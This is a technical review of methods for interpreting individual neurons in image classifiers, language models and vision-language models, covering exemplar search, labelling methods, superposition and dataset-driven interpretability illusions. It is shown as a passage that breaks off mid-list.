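# Interpreting individual neurons in language models and vision-language models

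## How neurons are interpreted in image classifiers, and what a neuron is in a transformer

A neural network computes its output in layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs one number, its activation. Engineers don't choose what each neuron responds to, but interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have found neurons that activate mainly for things people have words for, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels.

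Most methods for finding and naming such neurons grew up around image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a category such as "sea lion" or "kitchen". Researchers have since carried them over to language models, which predict the next piece of a text, and to vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. For images, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a query set, a large collection of images (some papers call it a probing dataset).
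2. Run the images through the network and record the neuron's activation on each one.
3. Take the exemplars, the images or image regions that activate the neuron most strongly.
4. Name what the exemplars share.

In a convolutional network, the older standard design for image classifiers, a small filter slides over the whole picture and produces a grid of activations, one for each location. Papers on labelling neurons usually treat the whole grid as the output of a single neuron, but usage varies. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of interpretability methods, uses "neuron" both for the elements of such grids and for units in ordinary, fully connected layers.

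The choice of query set limits what can be learned about a neuron. If the set contains no snowploughs, a neuron that responds to snowploughs will seem to respond to something else, or to nothing. As Räuker and colleagues point out, this applies to every method that relies on a dataset, and methods that use labelled data also depend on the quality of the labels.

### Network Dissection

Inspecting exemplars by eye is practical for a few neurons but impractical for thousands. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) replaced the human observer with labelled images and a formula. Its dataset, Broden, combines five existing image collections and has labels for more than a thousand scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

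For each neuron $k$ they find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every location in every image. They then enlarge the neuron's coarse grid to the size of the picture and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. The label supplies a second mask, $L_c(x)$, the pixels that show concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union of the two masks, summed over the dataset:

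$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 100 pixels in all, and the label "lamp" covers 300, of which 40 lie inside the mask. The union is 100 + 300 − 40 = 360 pixels, so the score is 40/360, or about 0.11. If the label "wall" covers 5,000 pixels, of which 60 lie inside the mask, its score is 60/5,040, or about 0.01. The neuron therefore gets the label "lamp", even though more of its mask falls on wall than on lamp.

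Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is low. At a score of 0.05, the two masks share only a twentieth of their combined area, so the label is the best match on the list, but other things may also activate the neuron. The cutoff also disadvantages common concepts. If the neuron's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than an eighth of them can't reach 0.04, even when the neuron's mask lies entirely inside the concept's. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to rank networks, and they reported that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the cutoff.

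Human raters checked the labels on a version of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier design, trained to recognise places. For each neuron, they saw 15 images with the active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. These percentages cover only the neurons for which raters had already endorsed a human label, 194 out of 256 in the last layer.

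A further experiment compared single neurons with random mixtures of them. The activations of 256 neurons define a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Rotating the axes at random produces 256 new units, each a mixture of the old neurons, and loses no information, since the next layer could undo the rotation. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts that had a matching unit fell by 80%. It should have stayed about the same if meaningful directions lay everywhere in the space. Individual neurons in this network are therefore much better units to label than random mixtures of them. Well-chosen directions might be better still, but the experiment did not test them.

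### From a fixed list to free text

Network Dissection can only return words that are already in Broden. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, give the example of a neuron that activates for grass near animals but not for grass without animals, which no list of objects and textures will capture. Their method, MILAN, writes a phrase instead. It defines the exemplars of neuron $i$ as the set of inputs on which its activation exceeds a threshold, $E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$, and in practice keeps 15 images, with the threshold at the neuron's 99th percentile. It then looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

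$$\log p(d \mid E_i) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term reflects how likely a person is to describe these image regions with $d$. The second reflects how likely a person is to use $d$ for any neuron, and subtracting it penalizes vague phrases. Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2. Suppose people shown the exemplars would write "animals" with probability 0.10 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.05, while for an arbitrary neuron the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.0005. Ordinary captioning would choose "animals". The weighted scores are −1.84 and −1.48, so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

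Both probabilities come from models trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, with three people describing each neuron. On networks held out from training, MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity in meaning to the human ones, while Network Dissection's labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25. Ordinary captioning without the second term scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so much of the gain over Network Dissection came from writing free text. MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as describing a neuron for brass instruments as responding to noodle dishes.

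Collecting thousands of human descriptions is expensive, and a model trained on them may do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided the problem by using CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space, so that an image lies close to the words that fit it. Their method takes any set of unlabelled images and, separately, any list of words; most experiments used the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every image against every word, which gives each word, such as "nursery", a column of numbers with one score per image. The neuron also has a column, containing its average activation on each image. The neuron's label is the word whose column is most similar to the neuron's.

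The choice of measure for that resemblance mattered a good deal. Plain cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng settled on a measure that weights each image by the chance that it belongs among the exemplars, and otherwise follows the same logic as MILAN's formula. They tested the labels on the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one known class. With Broden's concepts as the word list, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of the neurons they could check, and Network Dissection for 44%. Hidden neurons have no known correct label, so people judged the labels instead, and found them a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The method has two drawbacks. Averaging over the picture discards where the neuron activated, and the output is still an entry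 from a list.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which addresses both problems by chaining together existing models. It adds crops of the strongly activating regions to the query set, which restores information about where in an image the neuron responds. A captioning model describes each exemplar, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the network under study processes them all. The method selects the candidate whose pictures activate the neuron most, with some weight on how closely they resemble the original exemplars. Crowd workers picked these descriptions as the best more than twice as often as those of the strongest rival method.

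*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) skipped the captions and showed a grid of exemplars directly to GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. GPT-4V tended to refuse when the exemplars had no obvious common concept, so the paper kept only a subset of exemplars that resembled one another. This makes the descriptions cleaner, but each one covers only part of what activates the neuron.

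In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) discard neurons and descriptions more readily. They first drop neurons with no marked preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop them to the active region and cluster the crops, so a neuron with two kinds of exemplars can receive two sets of labels. They use CLIP to propose two phrases for each cluster and an image generator to make pictures of each phrase. A phrase's activation rate is the share of its pictures on which the neuron exceeds its top-1% threshold from the query set. For one neuron, the exemplars suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", but the activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98 respectively, so only the coat description remained credible.

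On ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect. The comparison favors their method because they discard phrases whose rate falls below the initial average and then recompute the average over the rest. Without this verification step, their rate is 72.87%, which is still higher, but by then the method has already removed the neurons that are probably hardest to describe. On the final layer, where the class names are the correct answers, the two methods score almost the same (0.4547 and 0.4462 on a similarity scale). Generated images are also a weaker test when a network's own images look unlike anything the generator produces. For example, the rate dropped to 75.45% for a network trained on satellite photographs.

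The same work includes a small result from ablation, which means setting a neuron's activation to zero. When Ji and colleagues ablated a neuron that responds to cats' eyes, the classifier's accuracy fell mainly on cats and their relatives. Ablation gives evidence about whether the rest of the network uses the neuron's output, while exemplars and generated pictures can only show what makes the neuron activate.

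### The neuron in a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the parts of the model as reading from this stream and writing to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, called the unembedding matrix, to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

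Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The feed-forward block then works on every position separately, and its hidden units are what the literature on language models calls neurons. With bias terms left out, and with $x$ for the normalised residual vector at one position, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_{\mathrm{out},j}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(w_{\mathrm{in},j} \cdot x)$$

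Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, which in the original design turns negative numbers into zero. Neuron $j$'s input weights $w_{\mathrm{in},j}$ determine what it responds to, its output weights $w_{\mathrm{out},j}$ determine what it adds to the residual stream, and its activation $a_j$ determines how much it adds. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

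Recent models mostly use a different form. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron a second set of input weights, the gate, and multiplied the two results:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\mathrm{gate},j} \cdot x)\,(w_{\mathrm{in},j} \cdot x)$$

Swish multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so it leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. To keep the model the same size, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per block by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The gated models did better on most tests, but he offered no explanation for this. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use this form, known as SwiGLU.

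The change matters for interpretation because a gated neuron can have a strong activation of either sign. If the gate product is 3 and the other product is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other product is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream instead of adding them. The sign has no meaning in itself, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze note. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. This rule suits the older form, but for a gated neuron it misses cases where the effect on the stream is just as large. Anyone looking for exemplars of a gated neuron has to search both ends of its activation range.

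### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Naming what the exemplars share does not work for a polysemantic neuron, which activates for several unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) includes "unrelated" in its definition, which is sensible but leaves the observer to judge whether the inputs are related. Bau and colleagues, for example, found a neuron that activates on both horses and dogs and interpreted it as a generalisation of the two, but someone else might have called it polysemantic.

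A procedure that uses only the strongest activations can mislabel such neurons. If a neuron responds to both cities and dates, but somewhat more strongly to cities, all 15 exemplars may be cities, and the resulting label will seem accurate even though it omits dates.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. For example, ignoring the nonlinearity, a layer of two neurons could represent three features with the directions (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron has an activation of 0.5 for either of the first two features, so it looks polysemantic. The activations of both neurons together still distinguish all three features, as long as only one is present.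 If all three occur at once, the vectors cancel and both activations are zero. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn arrangements of this kind. In one of their models, some neurons were polysemantic and others cleanly interpretable, a mixture that also occurs within single layers of real networks. They also noted that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. It is less certain how far the toy results explain these observations in real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real models too, but were much less confident that its geometry would carry over. *Polytope Lens* treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons,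 and Räuker and colleagues, also in 2022, still considered the origin of polysemantic neurons an open question.

All of this is consistent with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, because neurons can be mixtures themselves and still be far easier to label than random mixtures. Better units may exist, and sparse autoencoders, which learn new directions from a model's activations, are the main attempt to find them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many of the features they find are substantially more monosemantic than neurons (a monosemantic unit responds to a single kind of input).

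### Models that take both images and text

Vision-language models come in two main designs. A contrastive model such as CLIP has separate networks for images and text, each of which turns its input into a single vector. Training on batches of captioned images raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The trained model can classify an image by comparing its vector with those of candidate labels, but it cannot generate text. A generative model such as LLaVA can write answers to questions about an image. An image network divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each one, and a small connecting network converts these into vectors of the size that the language model uses for its tokens. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model alongside the tokens of the user's question, and the same feed-forward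 neurons process both.

### Where the image procedure no longer fits

Text is a sequence of discrete tokens, unlike images, which are continuous and spread out in space. A neuron in a language model has one activation per token, so an exemplar is a passage with a number attached to each token, and someone has to decide how much of the passage to show. Network Dissection's pixel masks have no direct counterpart in text unless someone labels the tokens. An experimenter can also change an image gradually to see when a neuron stops responding, but can't change text the same way, because no token is halfway between "cat" and "car".

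Context is a bigger difficulty. A convolutional neuron's activation at one location depends only on a fixed-size patch around it, so the patch contains everything that caused the activation. Attention lets a neuron's activation depend on distant parts of the input too. A neuron may activate on the word "bank" only when the text mentioned a river three paragraphs earlier, and an excerpt that starts after that mention omits the cause. Image transformers also use attention, and MILAN's labels covered one of them, so this difference comes from the architecture more than from the kind of data.

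In an image classifier, only the neurons in the final layer are labeled, each with one class, and hidden neurons feed into further hidden neurons. In a transformer, every neuron's output weights lie in the same space as the residual stream, which the model eventually turns into scores for tokens. A researcher can therefore multiply a neuron's output weights by the output matrix to see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely, a technique called vocabulary projection. A neuron can thus have two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of what it promotes, and these may differ.

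Vision-language models take both images and text as input. A dog can reach the model as a few dozen visual tokens or as the single token "dog", so a query set containing only pictures or only text will miss any responses a neuron has to the other kind of input. Visual tokens are also harder to use as exemplars, because they don't correspond to words and a researcher has to trace them back to a patch of the picture. A neuron that responds to the same concept in both images and text is called multimodal, though papers differ on what counts as a response.

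## Finding the text that activates a neuron

Researchers found interpretable units in language models before the transformer existed. Recurrent networks were then the standard design. They read a text one character or word at a time and update a set of stored numbers at each step. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured each character by the value of one memory cell and looked for patterns. One cell tracked line length, with a value that started high and fell with every character until the next newline. Other cells turned on inside quotation marks or comments, and the value of another rose with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed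 error signals back over only 100 characters.

The line-length cell's pattern is in how its value changes along the text. A list of its strongest activations would have shown only the beginnings of lines, so it would have been a poor way to find the cell.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) started with a concept and found a unit for it. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, then fitted a classifier to predict from those units whether a review was positive or negative. The fitting procedure favoured classifiers that use few units, and one unit stood out. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network generated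 mostly positive or mostly negative reviews respectively, though some of the negative ones still contained praise.

Both papers studied memory cells, which carry a value from one step to the next. A feed-forward neuron in a transformer has no such memory and receives information about earlier text only through attention.

### From a corpus to a query set

For a transformer, the usual search has four steps:

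1. Cut a corpus into excerpts of fixed length.
2. Run every excerpt through the model and record the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Give each excerpt $x$ a single score, its highest activation: $s(x) = \max_i a_i(x)$.
4. Rank the excerpts by score and keep the top few as exemplars.

The number of excerpts varies between projects. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used the 20 excerpts that activated each neuron most, each 1,024 tokens long. GPT-4 wrote the best-known set of automatic descriptions, which covers the neurons of GPT-2 XL. For that set, OpenAI's researchers ran 50,000 excerpts and kept the top 20, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024).

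Using the maximum in step 3, rather than the average, affects which excerpts rank highest. If a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 9, 0 on one four-token excerpt and 4, 4, 4, 4 on another, the maximum ranks the first excerpt higher (9 against 4), but the average ranks the second higher (4 against 2.25). The maximum suits neurons that respond to a particular word, while the average suits neurons that respond to a topic or style throughout a passage.

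Many models receive a marker token before the first word of a text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that this marker accounts for most of the activations of many neurons, and they excluded it when looking for neurons that detect particular tokens. If the marker is included, the exemplars for a neuron that activates mostly on the marker could all peak on that same uninformative token.

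The corpus also varies, even for the same model. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf covers three projects from 2024 and 2025 that describe neurons of Llama-3.1 8B. One used chat transcripts and web pages (LMSYS-Chat-1M and FineWeb), another used The Pile, a mixed collection of text and code, and the third used C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. If two projects' descriptions of a neuron differ, the cause may be the text they searched rather than the way they wrote the descriptions.

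### The highlighted token need not be the cause

Tools for inspecting neurons usually highlight the token with the highest activation. In a model that reads from left to right, however, the activation at that token can depend on every token before it. Suppose a neuron gives these values:

| Text | Token measured | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The striker missed the penalty and the crowd left | left | 7.0 |
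| The violinist missed the rehearsal and the crowd left | left | 0.4 |
| The striker missed the penalty and the crowd sang | sang | 6.6 |

The neuron responds to football, and its activation happens to peak several words after the text has made the subject clear. The first line alone suggests a neuron for "left", perhaps in the sense of departing, but in the second line the same word in a similar sentence barely activates it. In the third line, changing the final word makes almost no difference. Only edited versions of the excerpt can establish this, because every unedited exemplar contains both the text that causes the activation and the word where it peaks. Text after the highlighted token can't have contributed to the activation, though it may help a reader guess what the neuron makes the model predict.

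For gated neurons, ranking excerpts by maximum activation covers only one end of the activation range. An excerpt with activations of 0.2, −5.7 and 0.1 scores 0.2 and ranks low, even though the neuron has a large effect at the second token. A second ranking, by minimum activation, finds such excerpts. The two sets of exemplars should be kept separate, because a single ranking by absolute value would mix them and make a neuron with one clear pattern at each end look polysemantic.

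Most neurons also activate rarely, so random excerpts reveal little about them, as Atkinson and Feucht note. If a neuron activates in one excerpt in a thousand, a random sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including such an excerpt. Ranking excerpts by activation solves this problem but produces a very unrepresentative sample. The top 20 of 50,000 excerpts are the top 0.04%, and a neuron may respond to quite different text at moderate activations.

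### One neuron on several corpora

A query set can mislead even when the exemplars share an obvious pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated units of BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads text in both directions. For unit 221, the top sentences from each dataset would have supported a confident label on their own, but the pattern differed between datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described dated historical events, such as an air battle in September 1940. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

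BERT places a special token at the start of each input, and researchers often use this token's final vector of 768 numbers to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of these numbers, rather than each feed-forward unit, as a neuron. Each neuron therefore had one activation per sentence, so there was no need to take a maximum over tokens.

The study used four datasets with a total of 624,712 sentences. One contained Quora questions, two came from Wikipedia and one came from novels. Annotators looked at groups of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern, without knowing whether a group contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each group, and both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, 82% of the 33 random directions and 14% of the 29 groups of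 random sentences. The patterns for a neuron changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset covers only a small part of English and occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

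This explains why the patterns differ. The second cause explains why there are patterns at all: BERT places similar sentences close together. If one sentence about song lyrics lies far out in some direction, its neighbours probably do too, so the top ten will look like a theme even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. The paper calls such a theme a local concept, meaning a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which the theme steadily increases. A global concept has such a direction across the whole space, and a dataset-level concept has one only within a single dataset's region.

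To look for directions of the last two kinds, they sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than would be expected by chance across all four, so BERT does have some global directions, but most of the patterns found in one dataset did not hold in the others.

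The third cause is the people. One annotator found patterns in 56% of the directions shown, and another reported 1.6 patterns per direction.

Unusual sentences are also overrepresented among top exemplars. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences most distant from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was an exemplar for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of sentences, so outliers don't explain it. Counting how many neurons share an exemplar is still useful, because a sentence that activates dozens of neurons reveals little about any one of them.

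They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. Pooling the datasets into one large corpus is not a substitute. When they compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other. A pooled ranking would therefore have drawn all ten exemplars from a single dataset, while separate rankings would have revealed both patterns. Three of the four projects on language-model neurons in Feldhus and Kopf's survey list only one corpus.

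It is less clear how far the result applies to feed-forward neurons. Random directions in BERT's final vector looked as meaningful as its individual units, whereas in AlexNet random mixtures of neurons did much worse than single neurons. Voita and colleagues give a reason to expect feed-forward neurons to behave more like AlexNet's. A nonlinear function acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, which encourages the model to align its features with single neurons. BERT's final vector has no such function. Bolukbasi and colleagues did see signs of the illusion in two earlier layers, but only in an informal check. The narrowness of each corpus, however, affects every kind of unit.

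### Dead neurons, token detectors and positional neurons

Voita and colleagues asked the simpler question of when a neuron is active at all, and they did not use exemplars. They studied models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters from OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. OPT uses the older, ungated feed-forward block, in which negative inputs become exactly zero, so a neuron is either active or not.

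Many neurons never activated on a corpus of more than 20 million tokens, which included encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, law and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were "dead" in this sense. Nearly all dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The exception was the 350-million-parameter model, which had none. The paper links this to the model normalising its vectors at a different point from the others.

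A neuron that appears dead may respond to something very rare. If a pattern occurs on average once in 10 million tokens, independently each time, a corpus of 20 million tokens has a 14% chance of not containing it. The corpus was about 1/9,000 the size of OPT's training data. Voita and colleagues accept that such neurons may be either dead or rarely active, and argue that early layers have enough neurons for some to be dedicated to specific, uncommon patterns. Dead neurons can't be counted the same way in newer gated models, because activations are almost never exactly zero and a researcher has to choose a threshold for calling a neuron inactive.

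Many of the neurons that did activate in the first half of the network detected particular tokens. A neuron counts as a token detector if it activates at least 95% of the times that one of its tokens appears, and if those tokens, five at most, account for at least 95% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 such neurons, most of which detected variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". An exemplar list cannot show that a neuron meets the first condition, because it leaves out passages where the word appeared and the neuron stayed inactive. It gives only partial evidence for the second. Most token detectors also make the model less likely to predict the word that triggered them. Other neurons responded to sequences of two or three tokens.

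Other neurons respond to where a token is and ignore what it is. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position, over texts of $T = 2{,}048$ tokens:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the neuron is active at position $p$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second has $f = 0.5$ and a score of about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A neuron that is active half the time at every position scores zero. They counted neurons above 0.05 as positional. This cutoff misses some clear cases. For example, a neuron that is always active at the first ten positions and never elsewhere scores only about 0.03, even though its activity depends entirely on position.

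In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off at regular intervals along the text, each shifted slightly from the next, and together they covered every position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no neurons with this alternating pattern. Their positional neurons had broader patterns, such as being active only before a certain point. The explicit position codes that OPT receives don't fully explain its positional neurons, because a small model trained without such codes also developed them.

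Ordinary exemplars are misleading for a positional neuron. The top excerpts will be about whatever the corpus contains at the positions where the neuron activates, and an annotator looking for a theme may well find one. Recording the position of each peak along with its text guards against this mistake. A neuron that activates only after position 1,000 will also look dead in a query set of 100-token excerpts, and including some longer excerpts guards against that.

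### Searching beyond the corpus

In image networks, researchers can get around the limits of a query set by creating the input themselves. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, survey the methods. The basic one starts with random pixels and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the neuron's activation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

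Synthesizing images solely to maximize a neuron's activation tends to produce images that look like noise, so most methods add a penalty for unnatural images. Synthesis can reveal responses that no photograph in the dataset would trigger. It can also separate things that photographs show together, such as a bird and the branch it sits on.

On text, the same update ends at vectors that don't correspond to any token. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0), "car" has (0, 1), and a neuron's activation is $x_1 + x_2 - 1.2$, or zero if that is negative. Gradient steps from (0.7, 0.7) soon reach (1, 1), where the activation is 0.8. Replacing that vector with the vector for either token reduces the activation to zero. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that earlier work on BERT ran into this problem.

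One alternative is to cut real text into very short pieces, so that a search can cover a great many of them. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called SASC. SASC runs every distinct three-word sequence in a corpus through the unit under study and passes 30 of the 50 that activate it most to the language model GPT-3, which proposes five descriptions. GPT-3 then writes sentences that fit each description and sentences that don't, and SASC selects the description with the largest difference in activation between the two groups.

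Because SASC needs only inputs and outputs, Singh and colleagues could test it on artificial units with known answers. They built 54, each of which gives high values to text about one topic, such as mathematics or sports. SASC recovered the right topic in 88% of cases when the word sequences came from a dataset about that topic, and in 67% when they came from a dataset picked at random from the 54. The units were the same in both conditions, so the difference was due to the choice of corpus. The effect of corpus choice may be larger for real neurons, since each artificial unit had a single, easily named topic. A method that used gradients to construct the input found the right topic only 9% of the time.

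Three words are too few to show whether a neuron depends on distant context. Neuron to Graph, by Foote and colleagues, instead starts with long exemplars and shortens them. It takes the token with the highest activation and restores the text before it one token at a time, stopping when the activation reaches half its original value. It then replaces each remaining context token with a blank and measures how far the activation falls. For the tokens that matter, a second language model suggests substitutes, and the method keeps those that preserve at least half the activation. In the football example, it would probably keep "penalty" and treat "crowd" as replaceable. The result is a graph of activating tokens and the context each one requires, which a computer can search or use to predict activations on new text.

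Shortening the text also moves the highlighted token closer to the start of the input, so the activation of a position-sensitive neuron may change for reasons unrelated to the deleted words.

Foote and colleagues built a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer model, using half of the neuron's 20 exemplars, and tested it on the other half. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted activations that are real with the share of real activations that the graph predicts, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A lookup table that ignored context scored 0.53 and 0.27 in those layers. Later layers were harder because their neurons depended on longer context and responded to more abstract patterns. One neuron responded to any repeated sequence of tokens, so no list of words could describe it. These scores are optimistic because the model's designers chose an activation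 function that encourages neurons to respond to one thing, and because the test excerpts were among those in the corpus that activated each neuron most strongly.

Graphs built from exemplars can still only cover text that resembles the exemplars. Thompson and colleagues return to synthesis, but they use gradients only to suggest changes. Their method starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. At each step, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible token swap would help, and the method tries 32 promising swaps per prompt and measures their actual effect. It never has to convert an in-between vector into a token. Since unconstrained search produces gibberish, the method maximises

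$$f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation on prompt $t$ and $H(t)$ measures how improbable a language model finds the prompt, averaged over its tokens. A higher $\lambda$ favours fluent text. No single value suits every neuron, so each of the eight prompts has its own, and the output is a range from fluent prompts with moderate activations to strange ones with high activations.

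Thompson and colleagues ran this search 60 times on a neuron in Pythia-12B (an open model released in 2023) that responds to phrases introducing an example. It activated for "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", for the misspelling "exmaple", and especially for odd combinations such as "ie for example". A corpus contains few such misspellings and almost no such combinations. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several cues. Ordinary exemplars, with one cue each, would not reveal this. But the combinations are poor evidence about what the neuron usually does, because at activations below 5 it also responded to many unrelated prompts.

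The search is not very reliable. Across the 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the example phrases. A fluent prompt can also be hard to interpret. For one neuron in layer 17, the best reasonably fluent prompt was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", which is consistent with many different descriptions of the neuron. *ADAPT* (2026), a later method of the same kind, tested whether a fluency penalty would help the search avoid dead ends, but found that stronger penalties led to lower activations.

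In practice, the choice between searching a corpus and optimising a prompt depends largely on compute. One pass over a corpus yields exemplars for every neuron in the model, while optimisation requires a separate search for each neuron. Optimisation therefore takes less compute for a handful of neurons but far more for a whole model.

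## Comparing activations across labelled text

A list of exemplars can suggest that a neuron responds to French, but it does not show how much French text leaves the neuron inactive or how often the neuron activates on Spanish. If the query set is labelled by language, a researcher can count both and report an error rate for the claim that the neuron responds to French. With labels, a researcher can also start from a concept and look for neurons that respond to it, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment of reviews. This search is limited to concepts that someone has labelled.

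### Logical formulas as labels

Network Dissection labels each neuron with one concept from a fixed list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They kept the same score, intersection over union. Here it is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one holds.

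There are far too many formulas to score them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with further concepts, using AND, OR and NOT.
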